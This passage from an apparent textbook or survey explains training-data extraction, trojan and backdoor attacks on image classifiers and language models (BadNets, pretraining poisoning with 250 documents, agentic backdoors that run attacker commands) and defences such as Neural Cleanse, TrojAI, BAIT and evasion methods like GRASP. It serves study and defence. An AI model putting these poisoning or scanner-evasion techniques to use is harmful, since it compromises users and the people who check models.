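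They then simulated a 90-day clinical trial using records of patients not included in the models' training data. One group started on the standard 10 milligrams a day, another on a dose from the ordinary genetic model, and a third on a dose from a private model. A model of the body's response to warfarin predicted how quickly each patient's blood would clot, and simulated clinic visits adjusted the later doses. They used these predictions to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

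At budgets of 5 or less, the noisy regression models raised these risks to as much as 1.26 times those of the standard dose. The standard dose ignores the patient's genes and therefore leaks nothing about them, so using a model with strong privacy was worse than using no model. The noisy models reduced some risks only at budgets of 20 or more, which gave the genes little protection. The groups' dosing rules differed only in the first week, but that was enough to cause harm.

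The trial was a simulation with 2014 methods and only 2,644 training records. With more records, the same privacy budget requires less noise relative to the data, so a larger study might find a usable compromise. If there is none, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model, though this loses the benefits of publishing it.

### Training data copied word for word

Generative models sometimes leak training data by reproducing an example outright, which avoids most of the dispute about inversion. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered photographs of individual people from image generators. They gave the generators captions from the training data, produced many pictures for each caption, and looked for near-duplicates among them.

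For text, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial language models on fourteen books. The experimenters gave a model the opening of a book and tried to get it to continue. They extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, both still in copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Most attempts closely copied at least part of the first chapter, then often drifted from the original. Most experiments ran only once, so these results are a loose lower bound on how much of those books the models had memorised.

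Recovering a long passage of training text word for word is stronger evidence of leakage than reconstructing a face, because anyone can check the output against the original without using another model to judge the match. General knowledge of English or of the author's style cannot explain such a match. Even if a model could guess nine words out of ten from context, its chance of getting 1,000 words in a row right would be about $0.9^{1000} \approx 10^{-46}$. The attacker recovers a particular training record, which Melis and colleagues said inversion does not do.

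However, the results for the books are a poor guide to the risk for private records. Famous novels are widely copied and quoted online, so the same passages may appear many times in a model's training data, while a patient's letter might appear only once. The experimenters also had each book's opening, and its full text to check the output against. An attacker looking for an unknown letter would have neither, and might not be able to tell a genuine letter from an invented one.

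## Trojans: planting a hidden behaviour through training

Someone who can add or alter training examples can poison a model. The crudest aim is to lower its overall performance, for instance by swapping the labels on some pictures so that the network learns wrong answers. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this label flipping with trojans, which cause a chosen error when a trigger is present but leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

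An attack that lowers a network's accuracy on normal inputs is easy to notice. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites an earlier attack on collaborative learning, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time. The paper points out that an ordinary accuracy test would probably have exposed the network before anyone used it.

The damage also depends on how much of the data the attacker controls. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a share $\varepsilon$ was corrupted, and compared them with matching models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. The relative increase on clean text roughly followed

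$$\Delta \approx C \, \varepsilon^a.$$

A simple argument predicts $a = 2$. The best weights for clean text minimise the loss on it, so a small displacement from them raises that loss in proportion to the square of the displacement, which is itself proportional to $\varepsilon$. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the size of the model and the length of training, which Halder and colleagues try to explain by the influence of rare examples. Still, for any positive exponent, the damage shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share falls, whereas trojans behave quite differently.

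### The training objective

The attacker wants right answers on ordinary inputs and a chosen answer on inputs with the trigger. Let $D$ be the clean training set and $P$ the examples the attacker copies from it. The function $\tau$ adds the trigger to a picture, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. Training on the combined data minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(\theta, x, y) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \in P} L(\theta, \tau(x), y^*).$$

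This is the usual training loss on a slightly larger dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to change the training program. A user who tests the finished model on clean pictures measures only the behaviour trained by the first sum. The test result may therefore be the same even if the second sum has made the model misclassify every picture with a trigger.

The two sums need not conflict. In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits, which is black in every ordinary picture. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight that connects the corner pixel to the class "7". On a clean picture the pixel's value is 0, so the weight adds nothing to the score. The gradient for this weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so it is 0 too, and only the triggered pictures change the weight. If training makes the weight large enough, the classifier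 labels every digit with a white corner pixel a 7, while its answers on clean digits stay the same.

Testing with random patterns is unlikely to find the trigger. A square of five by five pixels, each black or white, has $2^{25}$ or about 34 million possible patterns, and the tester would also have to guess the trigger's size and position. A small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is also weak evidence of a trojan. On 1,000 test pictures, the measured accuracy of a 95% accurate network typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points due to chance, which can hide the drop in accuracy caused by a well-made trojan.

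### BadNets: digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays a cloud company to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design and accepts the result only if it is accurate enough on pictures the company has never seen. A dishonest company could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer would notice the changed design. So the company has to encode both functions in the weights of the network the customer ordered.

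The digit classifier was a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.5%. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They added triggered copies of training pictures with false labels and retrained the network. In one set of attacks, they labelled triggered copies of one digit as another digit, and they tested all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The networks made the intended mistake on at least 99.91% of triggered pictures. Their error rates on clean pictures were between 0.45% and 0.67%.

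A harder version of the attack trained the network to classify each triggered digit as the next one, so a 3 became a 4. Boosting one class can't produce this result, because the network has to recognise both the digit and the trigger. The network still gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of triggered images, and its error rate on clean images was 0.48%. Some filters in its first layer appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

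The 2019 journal version, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, compares poisoning rates of 10%, 33% and 50%. Higher rates made the trojan slightly more reliable and the answers on clean pictures slightly worse, but 10% was enough. Even 10% is thousands of pictures. A company in charge of training can easily add that many, but an outsider probably cannot.

The second experiment used the detector Faster R-CNN and 8,612 pictures of American traffic. The network had to find signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Gu and colleagues pasted them onto training pictures, scaled to the size of the sign, and relabelled the stop signs as speed limits. They do not state a poisoning rate for this experiment.

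| Trigger | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports that ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is true for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb. The average also hides a larger drop for real speed-limit signs, the class the attacker had chosen as the wrong answer. All three trojaned networks were worse at recognising these signs, and with the bomb the drop was 12 percentage points. A customer who checked each class separately and knew how well a clean network should perform might have become suspicious.

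Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows how little the attacker has to do once the network is in use. The stickers that fooled unmodified sign classifiers needed patterns computed for those classifiers, whereas an attacker who controls training can teach the network to respond to almost any sticker.

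### A trojan that outlasts retraining

Many users download a trained network and adapt it to their own task, which needs less data and computing than training a new one. They often keep the convolutional layers, which turn a picture into features, and retrain only the last few layers, which turn the features into classes. Gu and colleagues tested whether a trojan survives this by adapting a trojaned network for American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs, using five classes instead of the original three.

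The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one built from an American network without the trojan. With the yellow square on the signs, the new network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other. The trigger still lowered accuracy because the convolutional layers contained groups of neurons that responded only to it, and the user had not retrained those layers. However, the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave.

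The better-known figure of 25% comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 before the user downloaded the network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, 25 percentage points below that of an untampered network on the same pictures. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. Multiplying by 100 reduced accuracy to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones. A stronger attack therefore carries a larger risk that the user will reject the network for its poor accuracy on clean signs.

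This attack works only if the victim downloads the attacker's file. Gu and colleagues examined two popular collections of trained networks, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library, and found security flaws in both that could let an attacker substitute a trojaned network during the download.

### Adding a trojan to a finished network

An attacker may also take a network that somebody else has trained, add a trojan and republish it. However, people who publish a network often withhold its training data. Retraining on triggered pictures alone would damage the network's other abilities, because there would be no ordinary pictures to preserve its usual answers. Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), solve this problem by using the network itself to generate both the trigger and a substitute for the training data.

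They begin with the trigger's shape and position, for example a small logo in one corner. Then they choose a neuron in one of the middle layers, normally the one whose incoming weights have the largest total size, since changes to the picture are likely to affect it strongly. They search for colours inside the logo that make this neuron respond as strongly as possible. If $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's response to picture $x$, $v$ is a high target value such as 100, and $M$ is a mask with ones inside the logo and zeros elsewhere, each step is

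$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, M \circ \nabla_x \left(v - f_n(x)\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\circ$ multiplies the two arrays value by value. In one face recognition network, this raised a neuron's response from 0 to 107, while a neuron they had picked at random did not respond at all.

Next they need pictures that preserve the network's ordinary answers during retraining. They produce one by model inversion for each person the network was trained to recognise, starting from an average of many public face photographs. The results mostly look nothing like the right person. That would be a failure in a privacy attack, but here the pictures only have to replace the missing training data. They also smooth the pictures with total variation, the penalty used for the printed glasses. Without smoothing, the retrained network learned the noise as a feature and was less accurate on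 real photographs (69.7% against 71.4% with smoothing).

Finally, the attacker uses every reconstructed picture twice. One copy keeps its own name, and the other gets the trigger and the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the path from that neuron to the target name and weakens other paths to it, so that the network does not start identifying ordinary faces as the target.

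Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a published face recogniser with 38 layers. When the trigger, a logo covering 7% of the picture, was present, the network identified strangers as the target every time and people from its own training set 95.5% of the time. Known faces are harder to override because the network already links them strongly to another name. Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. Across this and three other classifiers, for speech, age and the attitude of a sentence, the trigger worked roughly 89% to 100% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.5 points.

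Choosing a neuron in the middle of the network was important. A trigger built around an inner neuron worked on 100% of the known faces, but one of the same size designed to excite the target's output directly worked on only 18.7%. Making the trigger fainter also reduced its success rate on known faces, from 98.8% for an opaque square to 36.2% for one that was 70% transparent.

The whole attack ran on a laptop and took about two to eight hours for most of the networks. For the face recogniser, reconstructing pictures took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, which is inconsistent with the paper's own claim that the attack takes less than a day. Even so, the attack takes much less computing time than training such a network from scratch.

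An attacker can also make the altered network score higher than the original, so that someone choosing between the two by their published scores would pick the one with the trojan. Liu and colleagues retrained VGG16 on data that included the public test pictures users would judge it by. Its ImageNet score rose by 2.7 percentage points, and its trigger still worked 99% of the time.

Their last test used a driving simulator in which a network steered a car based on images of the road. They retrained the network to turn slightly right whenever a particular billboard was in view. Without the billboard, the steering error was the same as before retraining, 0.018 on the paper's scale. With the billboard, it was 0.393. Each small turn changed the next image the network received, and the car eventually left the track. The simulator had none of the lane-keeping checks or additional sensors that a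 real car might use to catch such a mistake.

### Attackers who can only add data

An outsider who slips pictures into a training set has much less power than a dishonest training company, which controls everything about the model, or someone who republishes a network and controls its weights. But the outsider probably has far more opportunities to attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, showed that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough to plant a trojan. The trojans targeted systems such as those that check a person's identity, and made the network give the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues also tried several defences, but none reliably removed the poison or detected triggered inputs.

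Wrong labels can reveal all these attacks. Anyone who finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit" in the data will delete it. An attacker can avoid this by putting the trigger only on pictures that belong to the target class, so that every label is correct. For the stop sign attack, the poisoned pictures would be speed-limit signs with a yellow square on them. The attacker hopes that the network learns to associate the yellow square with "speed limit" and later classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

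Done naively, this tends to work badly, because the network can already recognise the speed-limit signs by their numbers and has little left to learn from the square. As in the inversion attacks on faces, the usual loss has almost no slope once the network is confident. When the network is 98% confident in a poisoned picture's label, the size of the slope is only 0.02, so training barely changes the weights. In 2018, Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry proposed making the poisoned pictures harder to recognise, for example with a small adversarial perturbation, before adding the trigger. If the confidence falls to 30%, the size of the slope rises to 0.7, 35 times as large, and the trigger is the most reliable clue left in the picture. A person checking the data would see a slightly odd picture with the right label.

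Chen and colleagues showed that a trigger can also be an ordinary physical object, which suits an attacker who has to appear in front of a camera. EOT has to search for a pattern that works from many angles, but a trojaned network learns to recognise its trigger much as it learns to recognise anything else. If the poisoned pictures show a pair of glasses at many sizes and angles, the network has a good chance of recognising the glasses at others. However, a common object will sometimes set off the trojan by accident, and a run of strange mistakes could reveal it. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a style of writing.

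### Why the web can be poisoned

Large language models begin with pretraining, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and there is too much of it for people to check.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning training data collected from the web is practical. Many image datasets list web addresses instead of containing the images. When a website's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Volunteers revert bad edits to Wikipedia, but developers often train on snapshots taken at predictable times. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if a volunteer reverts the page minutes later.

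By one estimate, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, calculate that this is about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of training text. But Wikipedia is a small part of the text that models learn from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts its share at 0.067% of the documents in a modern collection, and examines whether attackers can reach the much larger body of ordinary web pages. The poisoned text would have to appear on pages that a crawler visits, get through the developers' filters, and still affect the finished model.

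Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, so altering 6.5% of it poisons about 0.004% of the collection. An earlier study of pretraining by Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1%. Wikipedia might therefore be too small to matter if a trojan needs a fixed share of the data, so it is important to know whether it needs a fixed share or a fixed number of documents.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

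Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave each size about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on far more clean text than the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

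The trojan made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, a short made-up tag. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the tag and several hundred random tokens. To test the models, Souly and colleagues had each one continue 300 openings of ordinary documents with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the two continuations, a measure that is higher for gibberish than for coherent text. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

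With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the increase was above 200. With 100 documents it failed. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

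The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model, which was trained on the usual 12 billion tokens. That share was about 22 times as large as for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length, but the attack used only 250, which one person could write or generate.

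One likely reason, as with the corner pixel, is that clean text never contains the made-up tag, so adding more of it gives the model no examples of normal text following the tag. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset dilution by the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The result also held for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages through OpenAI's public service, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get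 the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger.

### Limits and later results

The claim that the number is nearly constant rests on a main experiment that tested only three amounts of poison. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for every model size tested, but it could still have risen from, say, 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. The similar strength of the attack throughout training makes a large rise less likely. The number also depends on training settings. In one test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing how far each training step moved the weights reduced the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

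Producing gibberish is also a modest goal, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a trojan that makes a model help with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. On the web, a quality filter might remove a document that ends in several hundred random tokens.

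The language-switching attack also slowly became less successful when Souly and colleagues continued to train the Pythia models on clean text. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning the Pythia models to do the opposite, answering German questions in English, reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful goal. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The attacker could poison only the pretraining text, and all later training data were clean. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the trigger could still make the finished agents run a command of the attacker's choice. The poison had no visible effect on general ability.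 After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, and a clean model averaged 58.3%.

Success depended heavily on the trigger. In the largest model, ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own files worked for 92.7% of the test requests, while a rare string that the attacker would have to plant worked for 10.5%. A request counted as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so an agent that ran it in only 8% of attempts would score about 93%. This generous measure is realistic for an attacker who needs to succeed once among many users, but much less so for one with a single chance.

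These results extend the work of Souly and colleagues without replicating it. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The ordinary trigger's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Their main poisoning rate amounts to about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, is close to that figure at about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes ran the attacker's command.

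## Detecting and removing trojans

A defender who has a network's weights can compute gradients, as an attacker can, and use them to search for a trojan's trigger. Testing the network's accuracy or guessing at triggers is unlikely to expose the trojan.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed searching for the smallest change that makes a network assign every input to a given class, then comparing the size of that change across classes. To make a clean network read every traffic sign as a speed limit, an attacker would have to cover a good part of each picture. If the network has a trojan triggered by a small yellow square, adding that square is enough. A class that takes an unusually small change to reach is therefore probably the attacker's target.

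The defender needs the trained network and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but not the poisoned training data. For each class $y_t$, the search looks for a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture:

$$x' = (1 - m) \circ x + m \circ \Delta.$$

The defender then solves

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\theta, x', y_t)\right] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

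The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the network assigned more than 99% of the clean pictures, once altered, to $y_t$. The search is much like making an adversarial patch, except that the optimiser also makes the patch as small as it can.

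The search gives one pattern size per class, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspicious. Suppose a network has seven classes and the patterns cover 12, 62, 66, 70, 74, 79 and 85 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 58, 8, 4, 0, 4, 9 and 15, and their median is 8. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The 12-pixel pattern lies $58 / 11.9 \approx 4.9$ of these units below the median. The test flags any class more than 2 units below, so it flags only this one. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the suspicious value inflates it. Here it would be about 22, putting the same pattern only 2.3 standard deviations below the mean.

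Wang and colleagues tried the test on four networks they had trojaned with the BadNets method and two that Liu, Ma and colleagues had made for their trojaning attack. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. On the BadNets networks, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place and roughly the right shape. On the other two, the search found a much smaller pattern in a different part of the picture, covering about 311 pixels instead of 3,481 in one case. This pattern still set off the trojan, though the attacker had not designed it.

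The test also flagged 23 harmless classes in a trojaned network that recognised 1,283 people. If sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of harmless classes, or 29 in a network that large, would fall below the threshold by chance. None did in the clean version of the same network, so the curve is only a rough guide. However, a handful of clean networks is far too few to measure the test's false-alarm rate.

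Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Stopping each search early, then finishing it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, cut this to 1.3 hours.

An attacker who knows about the test can remove the contrast it depends on. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a square trigger no longer stood out when it was larger than 14 by 14. Trojans also stopped standing out when more than 8 of the 43 classes had one, although the search still reconstructed each trigger correctly. The test can also miss a trigger that works only on stop signs, because no small pattern then sends every sign to the target class. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but with 43 classes that takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

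### Screening data and probing whole models

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier defence called activation clustering, in which the defender records the network's internal activations for every picture in a class and checks whether they form two separate groups. In the speed-limit class, for example, a genuine sign activates the features of speed-limit signs, while a mislabelled stop sign with a yellow square activates the features of stop signs and of the square.

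This method requires the poisoned data, which someone who downloads a finished network doesn't have. It should also work less well when the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, since they then belong to the class. The method also needs enough poisoned examples to form a visible group, and 250 documents scattered through a web-scale collection are unlikely to form one.

Kolouri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether a network has a trojan. They first trained hundreds of clean and trojaned networks for the same task. Then they ran each network on a few artificial pictures, joined its raw scores into one list, and gave the list to the classifier. They adjusted the pictures along with the classifier to separate clean networks from trojaned ones as well as possible. To check a new network, a user runs it on perhaps ten of these pictures and gives the scores to the classifier.

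The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The method scored close to 1 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The test networks had triggers that were absent from the classifier's training data, but all were small square patches of the same size as the training triggers. The results therefore don't show whether the method can detect a trojan triggered by a pair of glasses or a colour filter. The defender must also be able to train hundreds of comparable networks, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

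### Pruning and retraining

Some defences try to repair the network without first checking it for a trojan. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, assuming that some of them respond only to the trigger, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. The defender needs a small set of trusted pictures. Its inventors added the retraining because they found that an attacker who anticipated pruning could plant a trojan that pruning alone would not remove. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly made their traffic-sign network less accurate.

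A reconstructed trigger makes the repair more precise. Wang and colleagues used their reconstructed triggers to find the neurons that responded most strongly, then switched those neurons off. In the traffic-sign network, they had to remove 30% of the neurons in one layer to bring the attack's success rate close to 0%, which lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. In one of the face recognisers from Liu's team, removing 30% stopped most attacks that used the reconstructed trigger, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time because the two triggers activated somewhat different neurons.

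Retraining worked better. They put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of a sample of clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the sample once. For comparison, they also retrained each network on clean pictures without the trigger. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger:

| Network | Before repair | Retrained with reconstructed trigger | Retrained on clean pictures only |
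|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| 1,283 faces (BadNets) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| 65 faces (BadNets) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2,622 faces, square trigger (Liu) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| 2,622 faces, watermark trigger (Liu) | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining with the reconstructed trigger lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 3.6 points. Retraining on clean pictures alone hardly affected the BadNets trojans, as one would expect if those pictures never contain the trigger and so give the network no correction. It almost completely removed the other two trojans, which were made with Liu's method. Wang and colleagues suggest that Liu's method retunes a few specific neurons, so a small disturbance is enough to disable the trojan, while BadNets spreads it over every layer.

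### The TrojAI programme

Researchers usually test a detector on trojans they have planted themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up a more independent test in a programme called TrojAI, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Competing teams wrote programs that took a trained model and returned the probability that it had a trojan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these programs on hidden models, on machines cut off from the internet. The organisers built 19,264 models in total, about half of them trojaned, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

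Two approaches dominated. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model at all. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar ones for comparison, but the signs of a trojan faded as models grew. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing and was, in the judgement of Reese and colleagues, arguably the most successful. These are the best scores in selected rounds among three teams working on trigger reconstruction and related methods:

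| Task | Round | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Moving through a simulated maze | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
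| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are high, but a scanner with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms for practical use. Suppose ten of the 10,000 models in a public library have trojans, and a scanner detects nine of them but also flags 5% of the clean models. It then flags about 500 clean models, so fewer than one in fifty flagged models has a trojan.

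False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI, partly because clean models contain shortcuts that closely resemble trojans. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a search for triggers will find that shortcut too. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. An attacker could exploit them even though nobody planted them, so whether flagging one counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know.

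Detectors also adapted to the details of each round, such as how long the organisers had trained the models, and a method for images often needed heavy reworking for text. Gradient-based reconstruction works because patterns that nearly match the trigger also tend to set off the trojan, so the optimiser can approach the trigger gradually. One of the teams developed an attack, GRASP, that trains the model to respond much less to these near matches, which leaves the optimiser little gradient to follow.

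Some detection programs also struggled with trojans that often fail. Trojans in the language-model round had to work more than 95% of the time. The organisers also tested the four programs with perfect scores on 12 more models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst program did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05 on weak trojans. The language-model result is based on very few models, but it matters because an attacker who can try many times doesn't need a reliable trojan.

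In its last year, the programme turned to removal. The organisers scored each repair by the share of the attack it removed, multiplied by the share of ordinary performance that remained:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. A repair that cuts the attack from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 80% to 76% scores $0.67 \times 0.95 \approx 0.63$. On the leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

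### Finding triggers in language models

Trigger reconstruction is harder for text than for pictures because an optimiser can't follow a gradient from one word to another as it can between pixel values. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI competition, instead inserts an unknown word that is a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The optimiser can adjust the weights smoothly, and the words with the largest final weights are candidates for the trigger. PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models for language tasks, about half of them trojaned.

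The defender of a model that generates text may know neither the trigger nor the output it produces. BAIT, a scanner published in 2025 by a team at Purdue University and elsewhere, looks for the output. It is designed for trojans that make a model produce a fixed sentence. Training on that sentence teaches the model to strongly associate each word with the next. If the defender adds the first word to ordinary prompts, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

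BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model continues it the same way, with high probability, across many unrelated prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 starting points, whereas a ten-token trigger would have about $10^{45}$ possibilities.

The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. Most had 7 or 8 billion weights, and three were closed OpenAI models the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. BAIT also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI, as did a method from SRI International. The SRI method looks for memorised text, meaning sequences whose second half is very likely after the first half but unlikely anywhere else.

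A perfect AUC means that some threshold separates all the trojaned models from all the clean ones. But the TrojAI test set had only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still have a 9% chance of flagging none of the six. BAIT also relies on a fixed output, so it has no single sentence to find if a trojan makes a model write different insecure code each time.

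This helps explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores on language models yet call such models an unsolved security problem. The models in that round had 7 billion weights, and the triggers and outputs were random sentences. They say existing methods are inadequate for larger models and subtler triggers, such as a topic or the course of a conversation.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

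Even better scanners may miss some trojans. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant trojans that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. The check reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which it differs from the clean version. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute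 and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

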